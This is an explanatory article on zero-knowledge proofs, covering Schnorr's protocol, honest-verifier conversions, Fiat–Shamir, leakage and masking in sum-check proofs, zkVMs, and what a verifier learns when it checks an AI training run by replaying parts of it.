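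This is not an attack on the key. Schoenmakers notes that no attack on Schnorr's protocol is known and that people can use it for identification if they wish. He also describes a variation by the cryptographer Tatsuaki Okamoto that has a proof against dishonest verifiers, though a weaker one. The prover holds two secret numbers and publishes *y* = *g*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*<sub>1</sub></sup> · *g*<sub>2</sub><sup>*x*<sub>2</sub></sup>, where nobody knows which power of *g*<sub>1</sub> equals *g*<sub>2</sub>. If *g*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *g*<sub>2</sub> = 3, again modulo 23, the secret pair (1, 2) gives *y* = 2 × 9 = 18. So do (9, 1), (6, 0) and eight other pairs, and every conversation fits all 11 pairs equally well.

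If a dishonest verifier extracted a pair, it would therefore usually be a different one from the prover's. From the two pairs together, one could compute that 3 = 2<sup>8</sup>, and finding that exponent is supposed to be infeasible. So no efficient verifier can extract a full key, although the proof does not rule out that a verifier learns partial information about the key. The protocol takes only a constant factor more work than Schnorr's.

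### Taking the choice away from the verifier

Honest-verifier protocols are much easier to design, so cryptographers have looked for general ways to convert them into fully zero-knowledge ones. Lecture notes from UT Austin give a simple method, in which the verifier commits to its challenge *c* before it sees *a*, so it can't choose *c* to suit *a*. A simulator can run the verifier until it opens its commitment to, say, 7, then rewind it to just after the commitment and send *a* = 4, for which the simulator knows the answer to 7 is 1. The commitment has to hide the challenge even from a prover with unlimited computing power, because a prover that knew *c* in advance could choose *a* to suit it, as the simulator does.

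The two parties can also choose the challenge together. *The Knowledge Complexity of Quantum Problems* (2025) starts from a protocol that has a one-bit challenge and is private only against honest verifiers. It replaces the verifier's coin toss with a secure joint computation, so that the verifier cannot steer the result. It then repeats the protocol several times in a row to reduce a cheating prover's chance of success. The conversion assumes that certain pairs of quantum states are easy to prepare and very different, yet computationally hard to tell apart.

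*Honest Verifier vs Dishonest Verifier in Public Coin Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Damgård, Goldreich and colleagues, 1995) gives a conversion that needs no such assumption. It applies to public-coin protocols, in which the verifier's messages are just its coin tosses, and it replaces each of those messages with a short game called random selection. With 1,000 possible challenges, for example, the verifier sorts them at random into 100 groups of 10 and sends the prover the sorting. The prover names a group at random, and the verifier picks a challenge at random from that group. A dishonest verifier can choose a favorite in each group, but it can't make any particular challenge come up more than once in 100 runs on average. In the actual protocol, the verifier sorts the challenges with a random hash function.

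Larger groups make cheating harder but simulation slower. A simulator that starts from an honest-looking transcript succeeds only if the transcript's challenge is the one the verifier would choose from its group, which takes about 10 attempts with groups of 10. A cheating prover that has prepared for one challenge can name the group that contains it, and passes one time in 10 instead of one in 1,000. Groups of a billion would make cheating much harder, but the simulator would need about a billion attempts. The group size therefore has to stay polynomial, which leaves a cheating prover a small but noticeable chance of passing.

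The simulator also has to succeed by chance in every round of a single attempt. With 20 rounds and groups of 10, it would need about 10<sup>20</sup> attempts, so the method works only for protocols with a fixed number of rounds. Damgård and colleagues add that their conversion doesn't apply to proofs of knowledge, so it can't be used to strengthen Schnorr's protocol as a proof that someone holds a key.

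*Honest-Verifier Statistical Zero-Knowledge Equals General Statistical Zero-Knowledge* (Goldreich and colleagues, 1998) removed the limit on rounds. In its version, the game picks a large set of challenges and the prover draws one at random. The simulator only needs the game to end in a set that contains the challenge in its transcript, rather than in that exact challenge, and it can find such a set in all but a tiny fraction of cases.

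A dishonest prover can now choose whichever challenge in the set suits it best. For a statement of length *n*, the sets contain 2<sup>*n*</sup> challenges, so its chances grow by up to that factor in each of the *r* rounds. To compensate, the designer first runs many copies of the original proof in parallel, which keeps it zero-knowledge against an honest verifier and pushes its error below 2<sup>−*n*(*r*+1)</sup>. After the conversion a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most

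2<sup>*rn*</sup> · 2<sup>−(*r*+1)*n*</sup> + *r* · 1/(2*nr*) = 2<sup>−*n*</sup> + 1/(2*n*),

where the second term comes from the imperfect randomness of the selection game. This is less than 1/*n*. For a statement 1,000 bits long, the chance is below one in 1,000, and three runs in a row bring it below one in a billion.

The converted proof has twice as many rounds as the original and remains zero-knowledge even against verifiers with unlimited computing power. Together with an earlier result by Okamoto, the conversion implies that every claim with an honest-verifier statistical zero-knowledge proof also has a proof that is statistical zero-knowledge against every verifier.

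For computational zero knowledge, the same equality already followed if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Vadhan's *An Unconditional Study of Computational Zero Knowledge* (2006) proves the equality without that assumption. It divides the true statements of any such problem into two kinds. Some have statistical zero-knowledge proofs, and each of the others can be used to build a one-way function, which supplies the commitments that the usual constructions need. The last step of the proof uses the 1998 conversion.

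These theorems concern which claims have a fully zero-knowledge proof, and do not provide an efficient version of any particular protocol. Vadhan states that the equality may not preserve the number of rounds or other measures of efficiency. The equality also does not make an existing protocol safe, so the altered Schnorr protocol still reveals its key to anyone who sends 0.

The equality may be useless for proofs of knowledge. Rotem points out that the bare claim that Schnorr's *y* is a power of *g* has a trivial zero-knowledge proof in which the prover sends nothing and the verifier accepts. This proof does not show whether the prover knows the exponent.

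### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

In the 1980s, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a more practical solution that removes the live verifier. In the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover computes the challenge itself by hashing the statement and its first message. Suppose the hash of *y* = 8 and *a* = 9 is 4. The prover computes *z* = 6 as before and publishes (9, 6). Anyone can recompute the hash, get 4, and check that 2<sup>6</sup> = 9 × 8<sup>4</sup> modulo 23. The reader of such a proof sends nothing, so it cannot choose a challenge dishonestly, and the hash spreads challenges as evenly as an honest verifier's coin tosses would. A guarantee that holds only for honest verifiers is therefore enough. *RFC 8235* specifies this form of Schnorr's proof and recommends it as a building block for making participants in other protocols follow the rules.

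The security proofs treat the hash as a random oracle, an imaginary function that everyone can consult and whose outputs are truly random. Real hash functions are fixed programs, and Schoenmakers gives a contrived case in which this matters. The prover answers a challenge *c* with *z* = (*c* − *F*(*a*))*r* + *x* for some fixed function *F*. This is safe against an honest live verifier, who almost never picks *c* = *F*(*a*), the one challenge for which *z* is the key *x*. If the prover uses *F* as the hash, every challenge is *F*(*a*) and every proof reveals the key.

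The hash must cover the statement as well as *a*. Otherwise a forger can pick *a* = 9 from the list without knowing its exponent, compute the hash (say 4 again), choose *z* = 6, and only then solve 2<sup>6</sup> = 9 · *y*<sup>4</sup> to get *y* = 8. The forger then has a valid proof that it knows the exponent of 8 without knowing it.

The challenge also has to be large when a hash function replaces the verifier. A live verifier gives a cheating prover one attempt, but a forger can rerun the simulator until the challenge it chose matches the hash. The slow version of Schnorr's protocol, with 72 one-bit challenges, is therefore unsafe here, because the forger can complete the rounds one at a time with about two attempts each, or about 144 in total.

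Anyone can check a Fiat–Shamir proof, so it works like a signature, and Schoenmakers obtains Schnorr's signature scheme by hashing a message *M* together with *a*. In the live protocol, a dishonest verifier can send the hash of *a* and *M* as its challenge, and the prover's answer then completes a valid signature on *M*, a message the prover may never have seen. This signature would convince any third party who trusts the hash, unlike an honest verifier's record. A prover that uses one key for both identification and signing is exposed to this attack. An efficient simulator that could imitate this verifier's view could also forge signatures, so Schoenmakers remarks that it is in a way good that Schnorr's protocol is not zero-knowledge.

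### The Goldreich–Krawczyk limit

In 1996 Oded Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk proved a general theorem about this tension. If a public-coin proof has a fixed number of rounds, gives a cheating prover only a negligible chance of success and has a black-box simulator, then the verifier could have checked its claim efficiently without the prover.

The argument uses a verifier that computes its challenges by hashing the messages it has received. A black-box simulator must work for this verifier too, so for a true statement it produces a transcript that passes. For a false statement, a passing transcript would be a forged Fiat–Shamir proof, which is infeasible to produce for public-coin proofs with few rounds. The verifier can therefore test any statement by running the simulator and accepting if the transcript passes. Rotem's result on Schnorr's protocol has the same structure. Simulated transcripts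 would be valid Fiat–Shamir proofs of knowledge, and an extractor would recover *x* from them, even though the simulator started with only *y*.

The theorem explains why the 1998 conversion leaves a noticeable error that takes extra rounds to remove. It also affects the proof that a map has a valid three-coloring. Running 1,000 rounds at once instead of one after another would save time, but the simulator would have to guess all 1,000 borders together. Rotem extends the limit to every public-coin proof repeated in parallel, however many rounds it has. He also notes that, under suitable cryptographic assumptions, earlier work implies that a parallel version of the coloring proof is not zero-knowledge, even with simulators that examine the verifier's code.

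The limit doesn't apply if the verifier keeps something secret. Goldreich and colleagues mention a proof that two networks are isomorphic, which takes a fixed number of rounds and is perfectly zero-knowledge against any verifier. This is possible because the verifier uses secret coins. A verifier that commits to its challenge in advance also has a secret, but the commitment adds at least one message.

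## Do short proofs hide the data they are about?

Schnorr's protocol proves one small fact, that somebody knows a key. A claim about a large computation, such as a program with a billion steps, usually needs a succinct proof, which is much shorter than the computation and much faster to check. One succinct proof can't hold all of a long secret, but it can reveal a piece of the data behind the computation, and a verifier who receives several proofs may be able to join the pieces together. In *Chosen-Instance Attack* (2024), Nicolas Mohnblatt of the investment firm Bain Capital Crypto calls it a common misconception that succinct proofs are too short to leak data.

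*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) defines succinctness and zero knowledge as separate properties. Many succinct proofs about large computations are not zero-knowledge, and the map-coloring proof is zero-knowledge but takes too many rounds to be succinct.

### Adding up four secret numbers

Many succinct proofs rely on the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced in the early 1990s. *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) surveys ways to build fast provers with it. The protocol convinces a verifier that the entries of a huge table add up to a stated total, without the verifier having to add them. To use it, designers turn a claim like "this program ran correctly" into a claim about a sum.

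Suppose that the prover's secret is this small table *f*, with all arithmetic modulo 101:

| | *y* = 0 | *y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0 | 3 | 5 |
| *x* = 1 | 2 | 7 |

The prover commits to the table and claims that it adds up to 17. Both parties treat the table as part of a polynomial,

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 − *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*,

which gives the four entries when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1 but also has values elsewhere, such as at *x* = 4. The exchange then goes as follows:

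1. The prover adds up each row and sends the line *g*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) = *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1) = 8 + *x*. The verifier checks that *g*<sub>1</sub>(0) + *g*<sub>1</sub>(1) = 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, here 4. The prover now has to show that the imaginary row *x* = 4 adds up to *g*<sub>1</sub>(4) = 12.
3. The prover sends that row as a line, *g*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) = *f*(4, *y*) = −1 + 14*y*. The verifier checks that *g*<sub>2</sub>(0) + *g*<sub>2</sub>(1) = −1 + 13 = 12.
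4. The verifier picks a random *y*, here 6, and computes *g*<sub>2</sub>(6) = 83. It asks the prover to open the commitment at the single point (4, 6) and checks that *f*(4, 6) is also 83.

A prover who claimed a total of 20 would have to send a different first line, such as the constant 10, because the values of 8 + *x* at 0 and 1 add up to 17. The two lines meet only at *x* = 2, so unless the challenge happens to be 2, the prover has to prove a false total for the next row as well. Each round here gives the prover one chance in 101 of escaping, and real systems make that chance much smaller by using far larger moduli. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the size of the table, so a table with about a billion (2<sup>30</sup>) entries needs only 30 rounds of a few numbers each.

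The verifier asked for one total and one point, but it also learned from the messages that the rows add up to 8 and 9. Chiesa, Forbes and Spooner (2017), in *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications*, point out that partial sums like these are in general extremely hard to compute, so the verifier could not have produced them by itself. This rules out the simulator that zero knowledge requires.

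After one run, the verifier has three independent equations about four unknown entries, which leaves 101 possible tables. Outside knowledge can shrink that number. If the verifier knows that every entry is a single digit, only two tables fit, the real one and one with 7 and 1 in the top row and 5 and 4 in the bottom row.

Suppose the parties run the same proof again and the verifier's random challenge is 2. The first message is the same, but the second is *f*(2, *y*) = 1 + 8*y*, with values 1 and 9. Within each column *f* is a straight line, so two points determine it. In the column *y* = 0, the value falls from 1 at *x* = 2 to −1 at *x* = 4, a drop of 1 per step, so it is 3 at *x* = 0 and 2 at *x* = 1. In the column *y* = 1, the value rises from 9 to 13, or 2 per step, so it is 5 at *x* = 0 and 7 at *x* = 1. The verifier now has the whole table, although it followed the protocol both times.

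### Points on a hidden polynomial

The same thing can happen to a much larger secret. In the general pattern that Mohnblatt describes, the prover encodes its witness as a polynomial and commits to it, and the verifier finally asks for the polynomial's value at one or more random points. Any *d* + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree *d* (one whose highest power is *d*), just as two points determine a line, so a verifier who collects *d* + 1 proofs with different points can recover the witness. Some protocols compare *k* neighboring values at a time and open all of them, which reduces the number of proofs needed to (*d* + 1)/*k*.

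Systems that commit to the polynomial with hash functions leak faster. A list of hashed values might not come from a polynomial, so the verifier has to open more of them to check. Mohnblatt puts the usual number at 20 to 50 per proof. At 50 openings per proof, a verifier could recover a polynomial encoding a million secret numbers after about 20,000 proofs, which a program could feasibly request.

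In an interactive protocol, the verifier can collect the points just by running the proof repeatedly and drawing its challenges honestly, as in the example with the table. This is harder with a non-interactive proof made with the Fiat–Shamir transform. The challenges come from a hash, so the same statement and witness give the same proof, and the verifier gains nothing from a second copy. It needs proofs of many different statements that share one witness.

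Ordinary applications routinely produce different statements about the same data. Someone who proves that an account holds at least 32 ether could spend the money and present the old proof again. To prevent this, applications attach a fresh number, called a nonce, to each proof and reject any proof that reuses one. Each nonce makes a new statement about the same account, which changes the hash. If one nonce gave the challenge 4 in the table example and the next gave 2, two non-interactive proofs would reveal all four entries. Some systems mix the public statement into the same polynomial as the witness, but the verifier knows the statement, so it can compute that part and subtract it.

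Mohnblatt's attacker chooses which statements the prover has to prove. If an application requires a new nonce at every login, the verifier doesn't need to choose them, because routine use supplies the points the attack needs. An honest-but-curious server could collect those points by keeping its logs.

Even one proof can identify its witness without revealing it. If a proof contains a commitment that is the same every time, two verifiers who compare proofs can tell that they dealt with the same secret. Kaviani and Setty (2026) faced this problem in *Vega*, a way to prove facts from a digital driver's license, such as that the holder is over 18. To save time, their prover reuses commitments to the license across proofs, but it first adds new randomness so that they look fresh. Their system also processes every license as if it had the same maximum length, since the true length could help link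 a person's visits.

### Mixing in random polynomials

One cure is to give the witness polynomial some randomness to spare. Suppose that the secrets are 3 and 5, encoded as the values of the line 3 + 2*X* at *X* = 0 and *X* = 1. Opening the line at 4 gives 11 and opening it at 2 gives 7, which together determine it. The prover can instead use

3 + 2*X* + *r* · *X*(*X* − 1),

where *r* is a random number. The extra term is zero at 0 and 1, so the polynomial still encodes 3 and 5. At *X* = 4, however, its value is 11 + 12*r*, which is equally likely to be any number modulo 101 whatever the secrets are.

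This protects one opening but not two. At *X* = 2 the value is 7 + 2*r*, and if the verifier subtracts six times this from the value at 4, *r* cancels and leaves −31. For any secrets *a* and *b*, the same subtraction gives 3*a* − 8*b*, so the verifier learns an equation relating them. The polynomial therefore needs at least as many random coefficients as the verifier will see openings, and the prover has to draw new ones for every proof. The prover must also never open the polynomial at 0 or 1, where the mask disappears. In the protocol of Chiesa and colleagues, the prover stops if the verifier asks for a forbidden point.

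Counting the openings correctly is harder than it looks. Haböck and Al Kindi (2024), in *A note on adding zero-knowledge to STARKs*, work through the count for a common family of hash-based proofs. Some of the verifier's questions use a larger number system, in which one answer carries the information of *e* ordinary values. The checks compare neighboring rows of the computation, which doubles the count, and the prover splits one large polynomial into *d* parts, which multiplies it by *d*. For *n*<sub>1</sub> questions of the larger kind and *n*<sub>2</sub> ordinary ones, the number *h* of random coefficients has to satisfy

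*h* ≥ 2*d*(*e* · *n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>) + *n*<sub>2</sub>.

With *d* = 2, *e* = 4, one large question and 50 ordinary ones, the total is 266. That adds very little to a computation with a million rows, but a designer who counted only the 51 questions would provide far too little.

These systems also leak data through folding. To show that its values come from a polynomial, the prover repeatedly folds the polynomial in half until it is short enough to handle directly. Each fold also halves the randomness, and by the end too little remains to hide the folded witness. Haböck and Al Kindi explain that the prover can prevent this by adding another random polynomial, about as long as the original, before folding starts. They list gaps in the treatment of zero knowledge in three systems, Plonky2, Risc Zero and Triton, and in an earlier summary by Haböck. Developers have since patched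 the three systems. The paper's proof covers only an honest verifier, which is enough when a hash function supplies the challenges.

Random coefficients in the witness don't hide the partial sums in sum-check, so those sums need their own mask. *zkComposer* (2026), a system for proofs about machine-learning models, masks them with a standard method. Before the sum-check starts, the prover commits to a random polynomial *k* and announces its total *K*. The verifier replies with a random number *ρ*, and the parties run sum-check on *f* + *ρk*, whose total should be 17 + *ρK*.

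Suppose that *k*(*x*, *y*) = 40 + 7*x* + 88*y*, whose four values add up to 47 modulo 101, and that *ρ* = 3. The new total is 17 + 3 × 47, or 57. The first message reveals row sums of 7 and 50 instead of 8 and 9, and the verifier can't recover the real ones without knowing *k*. Three random coefficients are enough to make every message random except for the relations that the verifier checks. For a table with a billion entries, a mask of this shape needs only 31 coefficients, one per variable and a constant. Aztec's *Sumcheck Implementation* documents a similar mask in the proof library of a blockchain project.

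The factor *ρ* is there to stop the prover from using the mask to hide a false total for *f*. Without it, a prover could claim a total of 20 for *f* and 44 for *k*, and the two errors would cancel. With a random *ρ*, they cancel only if *ρ* = 1. But *ρ* = 0 removes the mask, as a challenge of 0 did in the altered Schnorr protocol, so a prover interacting with a live verifier should refuse that value.

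At the end, the verifier still learns a true value of *f* at one random point. Chiesa and colleagues proved that their version of sum-check reveals only that value and the total, even to a malicious verifier. Their simulator needs only that one value of *f*, and random coefficients in the witness polynomial can keep it from exposing the data. In an earlier version, the verifier could learn a new value with each question it asked. The result doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about hard problems, but the prover must first provide a very long string that the verifier can sample anywhere.

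### Committing to the messages

The prover can also keep its sum-check messages secret and send hiding commitments to them. The verifier can still check the hidden numbers if commitments to two numbers can be combined into a commitment to their sum. In the small group from Schnorr's protocol, modulo 23, the prover can commit to a number *m* by picking a random *s* and sending 2<sup>*m*</sup> · 3<sup>*s*</sup>. With *s* = 4, the commitment to the row sum 8 is 13. With *s* = 6, the commitment to the row sum 9 is 4. Multiplying the two commitments gives 52, which is 6 modulo 23, and this is a commitment to the sum, 17.

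The prover reveals only that the two values of *s* add up to 10. The verifier computes 2<sup>17</sup> · 3<sup>10</sup>, also gets 6, and is satisfied that the hidden numbers add up to 17. (A real system uses a much larger group, whose exponents wrap around at the same modulus as the table.)

Additions are easy to check in this way, but a product of two hidden numbers needs its own small proof, similar to Schnorr's. Kothapalli and Setty note in *HyperNova* that this method makes the verifier do computationally heavy public-key operations, which is a particular problem when the verifier is a program on a blockchain. They propose a simpler way to make such proofs zero-knowledge, by blending the real solution with a random one.

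Suppose a prover must show that it knows three numbers with *xy* = *z* modulo 101, and its secret solution is (3, 5, 15). The two parties use a looser equation, *xy* = *uz* + *E*, in which the real solution has *u* = 1 and *E* = 0. Random solutions to this equation are easy to create. For example, the prover might pick (40, 7, 88) and *u* = 2, then set *E* = 3 so that both sides equal 78 modulo 101.

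The prover commits to both solutions, and also to a correction term, which is 2 in this case. The verifier then sends a random number, say 3, and the prover adds three times the random solution to the real one:

(3, 5, 15) + 3 × (40, 7, 88) = (22, 26, 77) modulo 101.

The same step gives *u* = 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 and *E* = 3 × 2 + 3² × 3 = 33, where the first term of *E* is from the correction. The verifier can combine the commitments in the same way and check that 22 × 26 = 7 × 77 + 33 = 572. It sees only the blended numbers, which are as random as 40, 7 and 88 were. A prover whose original numbers did not satisfy *xy* = *z* could pass for at most two of the 101 possible challenges.

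Blending in a random solution as long as the whole witness can take a lot of computation. In Vega, most of the witness consists of bits and other small values, which are quick to commit to, but a random solution consists of full-size numbers. Kaviani and Setty therefore run an ordinary leaky proof but commit to its messages, then express the verifier's checks as a small set of equations and blend only the solution to those equations. Since sum-check on a billion entries has only 30 rounds, this set is tiny compared with the original computation. For a license of 1,920 bytes, Vega produces a 108 kB proof in 92 milliseconds and checks it in 23.

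### "zk" as a name for short

In March 2026, the developers of Jolt, a system that proves a computer program ran correctly, added this technique to it. According to a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM*, the announcement from the research group behind Jolt, the system had lacked zero knowledge only because the prover sent its sum-check messages in the clear. Each round typically exposed four numbers, according to the Jolt documentation, a16z crypto's *Zero Knowledge*.

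The prover now sends one commitment in place of each round's numbers, which shortens the main proof. It then adds a second proof that the hidden numbers would have passed the verifier's checks. The total is only about 3 KB larger than the old proof and takes almost no extra proving time. To save space, the prover sends a succinct proof that the blended solution is valid instead of the full solution. That proof uses sum-check in the clear, which is safe because the blended solution contains nothing secret.

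Systems like Jolt are called "zkVMs", short for "zero-knowledge virtual machines", but a16z crypto writes that most of them are not zero-knowledge by default. Many people in the field use "zk" to mean that a proof is short and quick to check. *Proposal: OP_STARK_VERIFY*, a 2025 suggestion to have Bitcoin check such proofs, also notes that people call them "ZK" even when they lack the formal zero-knowledge property.

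The confusion is harmless if the data are public. *The Zero-Knowledge Property*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a verifier who wants to avoid repeating a computation on public data, where the partial sums reveal nothing secret. The same software becomes unsafe when the "zk" in its name leads someone to use it on private data.

Most zkVMs can add real zero knowledge by wrapping their proofs. The prover makes an ordinary, leaky proof and keeps it hidden from the verifier, then uses a different, zero-knowledge system to prove that it holds a valid one. Wrapping takes a lot of computation, and it often involves a trusted setup, in which someone generates the system's public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

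## What is a verifier shown when it checks a training run by repeating parts of it?

A zero-knowledge proof of a whole training run would hide almost everything from the verifier, but producing one takes an enormous amount of computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation needed for a cryptographic proof at 10,000 times that of running the program, or more. A replay check takes far less. The verifier repeats some of the training steps and checks whether the results match those the prover recorded. This requires real weights, training data and settings, so the prover has to hand some of them over.

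### Repeating a few steps

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Each step uses a batch of examples to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error on that batch:

*W*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *W*<sub>*t*</sub> − η · ∇*L*(*W*<sub>*t*</sub>, batch).

Here *W*<sub>*t*</sub> is the full set of weights after *t* steps, *L* is the loss and η is a setting called the learning rate. Anyone who has *W*<sub>*t*</sub>, the batch and the settings can repeat the step.

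The best-known replay check comes from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. It works as follows:

1. During training, the prover saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of each batch and the settings.
2. The prover encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. After that it can't quietly change the record.
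3. The verifier decrypts the record and tests whether the starting weights look like a random draw. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of learning of its own.
4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighboring checkpoints and selects the *Q* largest moves in each epoch (one pass through the data).
5. For each selected segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, repeats the *k* steps and measures the distance between its result and the next checkpoint. It accepts the segment if the distance is at most a tolerance δ.

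The encryption protects the record from everyone except the verifier, whom Jia and colleagues assume to be honest and trusted. Step 4 requires every checkpoint, even though the verifier replays only a few segments.

### Why the check needs a tolerance

Two honest runs of the same steps usually give slightly different weights, because computers round the result of every addition and the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

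Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of GPU split them differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found that three types of GPU produced different models even with the same software and random seed, and with deterministic settings switched on. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so the differences can grow over a run.

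The tolerance has to be larger than the differences that arise when training is repeated honestly, but much smaller than the distance between two models trained separately. Allowing for small differences also affects privacy, because the verifier then needs the weights themselves. It can't compare hashes, since two sets of weights that differ only in the last digit of one number have unrelated hashes.

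### Opening 20 segments out of 1,000

A year before proof of learning, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposed showing the verifier only a sample. Berghoff, who worked at Germany's federal office for information security, wanted others to be able to confirm that nobody had slipped manipulated data into a training run.

The prover puts the settings, a hash of each training example, the checkpoints and the batch lists into a hash tree. It hashes each item, then repeatedly hashes neighboring hashes together until one root hash remains, which it signs. To reveal one item out of 1,000, it sends the item and about ten hashes, enough for the verifier to recompute the root. The verifier picks some segments of the training run and receives the checkpoints at both ends of each segment and the examples used in between. Berghoff argues that this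 largely protects the prover's intellectual property, because the verifier may need only a small part of the data.

Repeating only a sample of a run protects the data much better than the model. If a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 20, it sees 2% of the batches. But each segment has a checkpoint at both ends, and each checkpoint is a complete copy of the model, so repeating one segment reveals two copies of the weights and repeating 20 reveals up to 40 (adjacent segments share a checkpoint). If the segments are chosen at random, there is also an 88% chance that at least one is in the last tenth of training, so the verifier will usually hold a nearly finished model.

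The data lose some of their protection if training goes through them more than once. Jia and colleagues calculate that the verifier can expect to see

|*D*| · [1 − (1 − *Qk*/*S*)<sup>*E*</sup>]

examples from a dataset of |*D*| examples, where *E* is the number of epochs, *S* is the number of steps in each, and the verifier replays *Q* segments of *k* steps per epoch. If it replays 2% of every epoch, it sees 2% of the dataset after one epoch, 18% after 10 and 87% after 100. The examples it doesn't see are not perfectly hidden either, because plain hashes let a verifier test whether a document it already owns is among them.

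Sampling also limits what the check can catch. If a forger has falsified *a* of *m* segments and the verifier opens *v* at random, Berghoff puts the chance that it opens none of the false ones at about

(1 − *a*/*m*)<sup>*v*</sup>.

If 10 of 1,000 segments are false, a verifier that opens 20 at random has an 82% chance of missing every false one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to open 258. It would then see about a quarter of the batches and, on average, 450 of the 1,001 checkpoints.

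The prover can reveal fewer copies of the weights by saving checkpoints less often. If it divides the run into 100 segments instead of 1,000, opening two still covers 2% of the batches but reveals at most four copies. But the check becomes much weaker, because a forger who falsifies a tenth of the segments escapes detection 81% of the time when the verifier opens 2 of 100, compared with 12% when it opens 20 of 1,000.

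### Forgers push designers to ask for more

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the definition of a valid training record. Every recorded state has to lie within the tolerance of what the training rule produces from the state before it:

*d*(θ<sub>*i*+1</sub>, *g*(θ<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)) ≤ ε for every *i*,

where θ<sub>*i*</sub> are the weights, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the batch, *g* is the training rule and *d* measures distance. A verifier that replays a sample tests only some of these conditions, and a forger can exploit both the choice of the sample and the tolerance.

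*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), written by many of the researchers who had proposed the original scheme, describes a way to fool the verifier. Since the verifier replays the largest updates, a forger can include a few large, genuine ones for it to check and fake the rest.

The tolerance allows an attack that Zhang and colleagues had devised earlier. Suppose a stolen model's weights are 10 units away from a random starting point and the tolerance is 0.1. The forger divides the straight line between them into 200 segments of 0.05 and picks training data that barely change the weights. The replay of any segment then ends almost where it began, about 0.05 from the next checkpoint, so the verifier accepts the record even though no real training took place.

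Fang and colleagues found that this attack stopped working on one image dataset when they made both the tolerance and the interval *k* ten times smaller. But with an interval ten times smaller, the verifier receives ten times as many checkpoints. Another of their repairs, which discloses nothing extra, makes the tolerance proportional to the size of the update, so an update of almost zero gets almost no tolerance. This stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop future ones. They say such a proof depends on open problems in the theory of deep learning.

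Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, disclose the most to the verifier. It receives all the training data, the code and every checkpoint, and they assume that it will keep all of it secret. They wanted the verifier to confirm which data a model was trained on, even if the prover was willing to spend more on a forgery than on the original training.

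By testing for memorization, the verifier can check every segment instead of a sample. Models briefly memorize what they have just seen, so the loss on a batch, compared with the loss on unused data, should drop most sharply at the checkpoint right after that batch. Checkpoints on a straight line between two models don't show this pattern. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, Choi and colleagues could recognize such checkpoints by testing 1% of the data. They estimated that these tests take 1.3% as much computation as training.

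The prover also has to hash the whole dataset and use that hash as the seed for the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one example then reorders all the data, so a forger can't design a batch to fit a particular moment in training. This defense needs only the hashes of the examples.

Even a verifier that sees all the declared data can't test for data the prover never declared. In the experiments, the memorization test did not detect secretly added data. Repeating a segment that contained the added data revealed it, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount added to a few segments would go undetected.

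Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to check a training run without showing the verifier the training record. The verifier first gets only hashes of the record. The prover later loads the record itself onto a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster compares the record with the hashes, replays segments and reports the outcome. Shavit also suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret so that forgers can't prepare for them, but then the prover can't tell how much the results of those tests reveal.

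### Making cheating unprofitable

Some newer schemes accept a chance that cheating goes undetected, as long as it is unprofitable. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one for a blockchain that rewards people for training models. The prover posts a hash of the weights after every stage. The verifier picks a few stages at random, receives the weights before and after each one, and repeats the training in between. A prover who skipped half the stages would pass a check of three stages about one time in eight, and would otherwise lose the reward.

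The verifier only has to make cheating unprofitable on average, so it can check only a few stages of training. For a run of *E* epochs, the number of weight copies it receives grows with the logarithm of *E*, or stays constant if the prover puts down a deposit. The scheme also fixes the random seed in advance, which determines the batches, so the verifier can require practically the same result when it repeats a stage. Different machines may still round differently, so Zhao and colleagues suggest using high precision and a tolerance too small to allow a useful attack.

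*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that pays an outside provider to adapt an open model. The company publishes the starting model, the dataset and the settings. The provider trains the model and posts hashes of its checkpoints on a blockchain. A random draw then selects the intervals to audit. For each one, the provider reveals the weights it was training and the optimizer state, the running averages that many training methods keep for every weight. Arun and colleagues note that for Adam, a common method, this state is twice as large as the weights.

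A committee replays the interval and compares gradients instead of weights. It computes one gradient from its own final weights and another from the provider's, using the same batch. It sorts the differences by size, because a single overall distance could hide a large change in a few places, and checks whether they stay within limits measured on honest runs across ten types of GPU. The check caught every shortcut that Su and colleagues tried, such as skipping part of a batch or training at lower precision. It also withstood a tailored attack that got past proof of learning and the memorization test in at least one setting each. With intervals of 2,000 steps, the provider stored and sent 1,996 times less data than with a checkpoint at every step, and the whole scheme added 14.3% to the computation.

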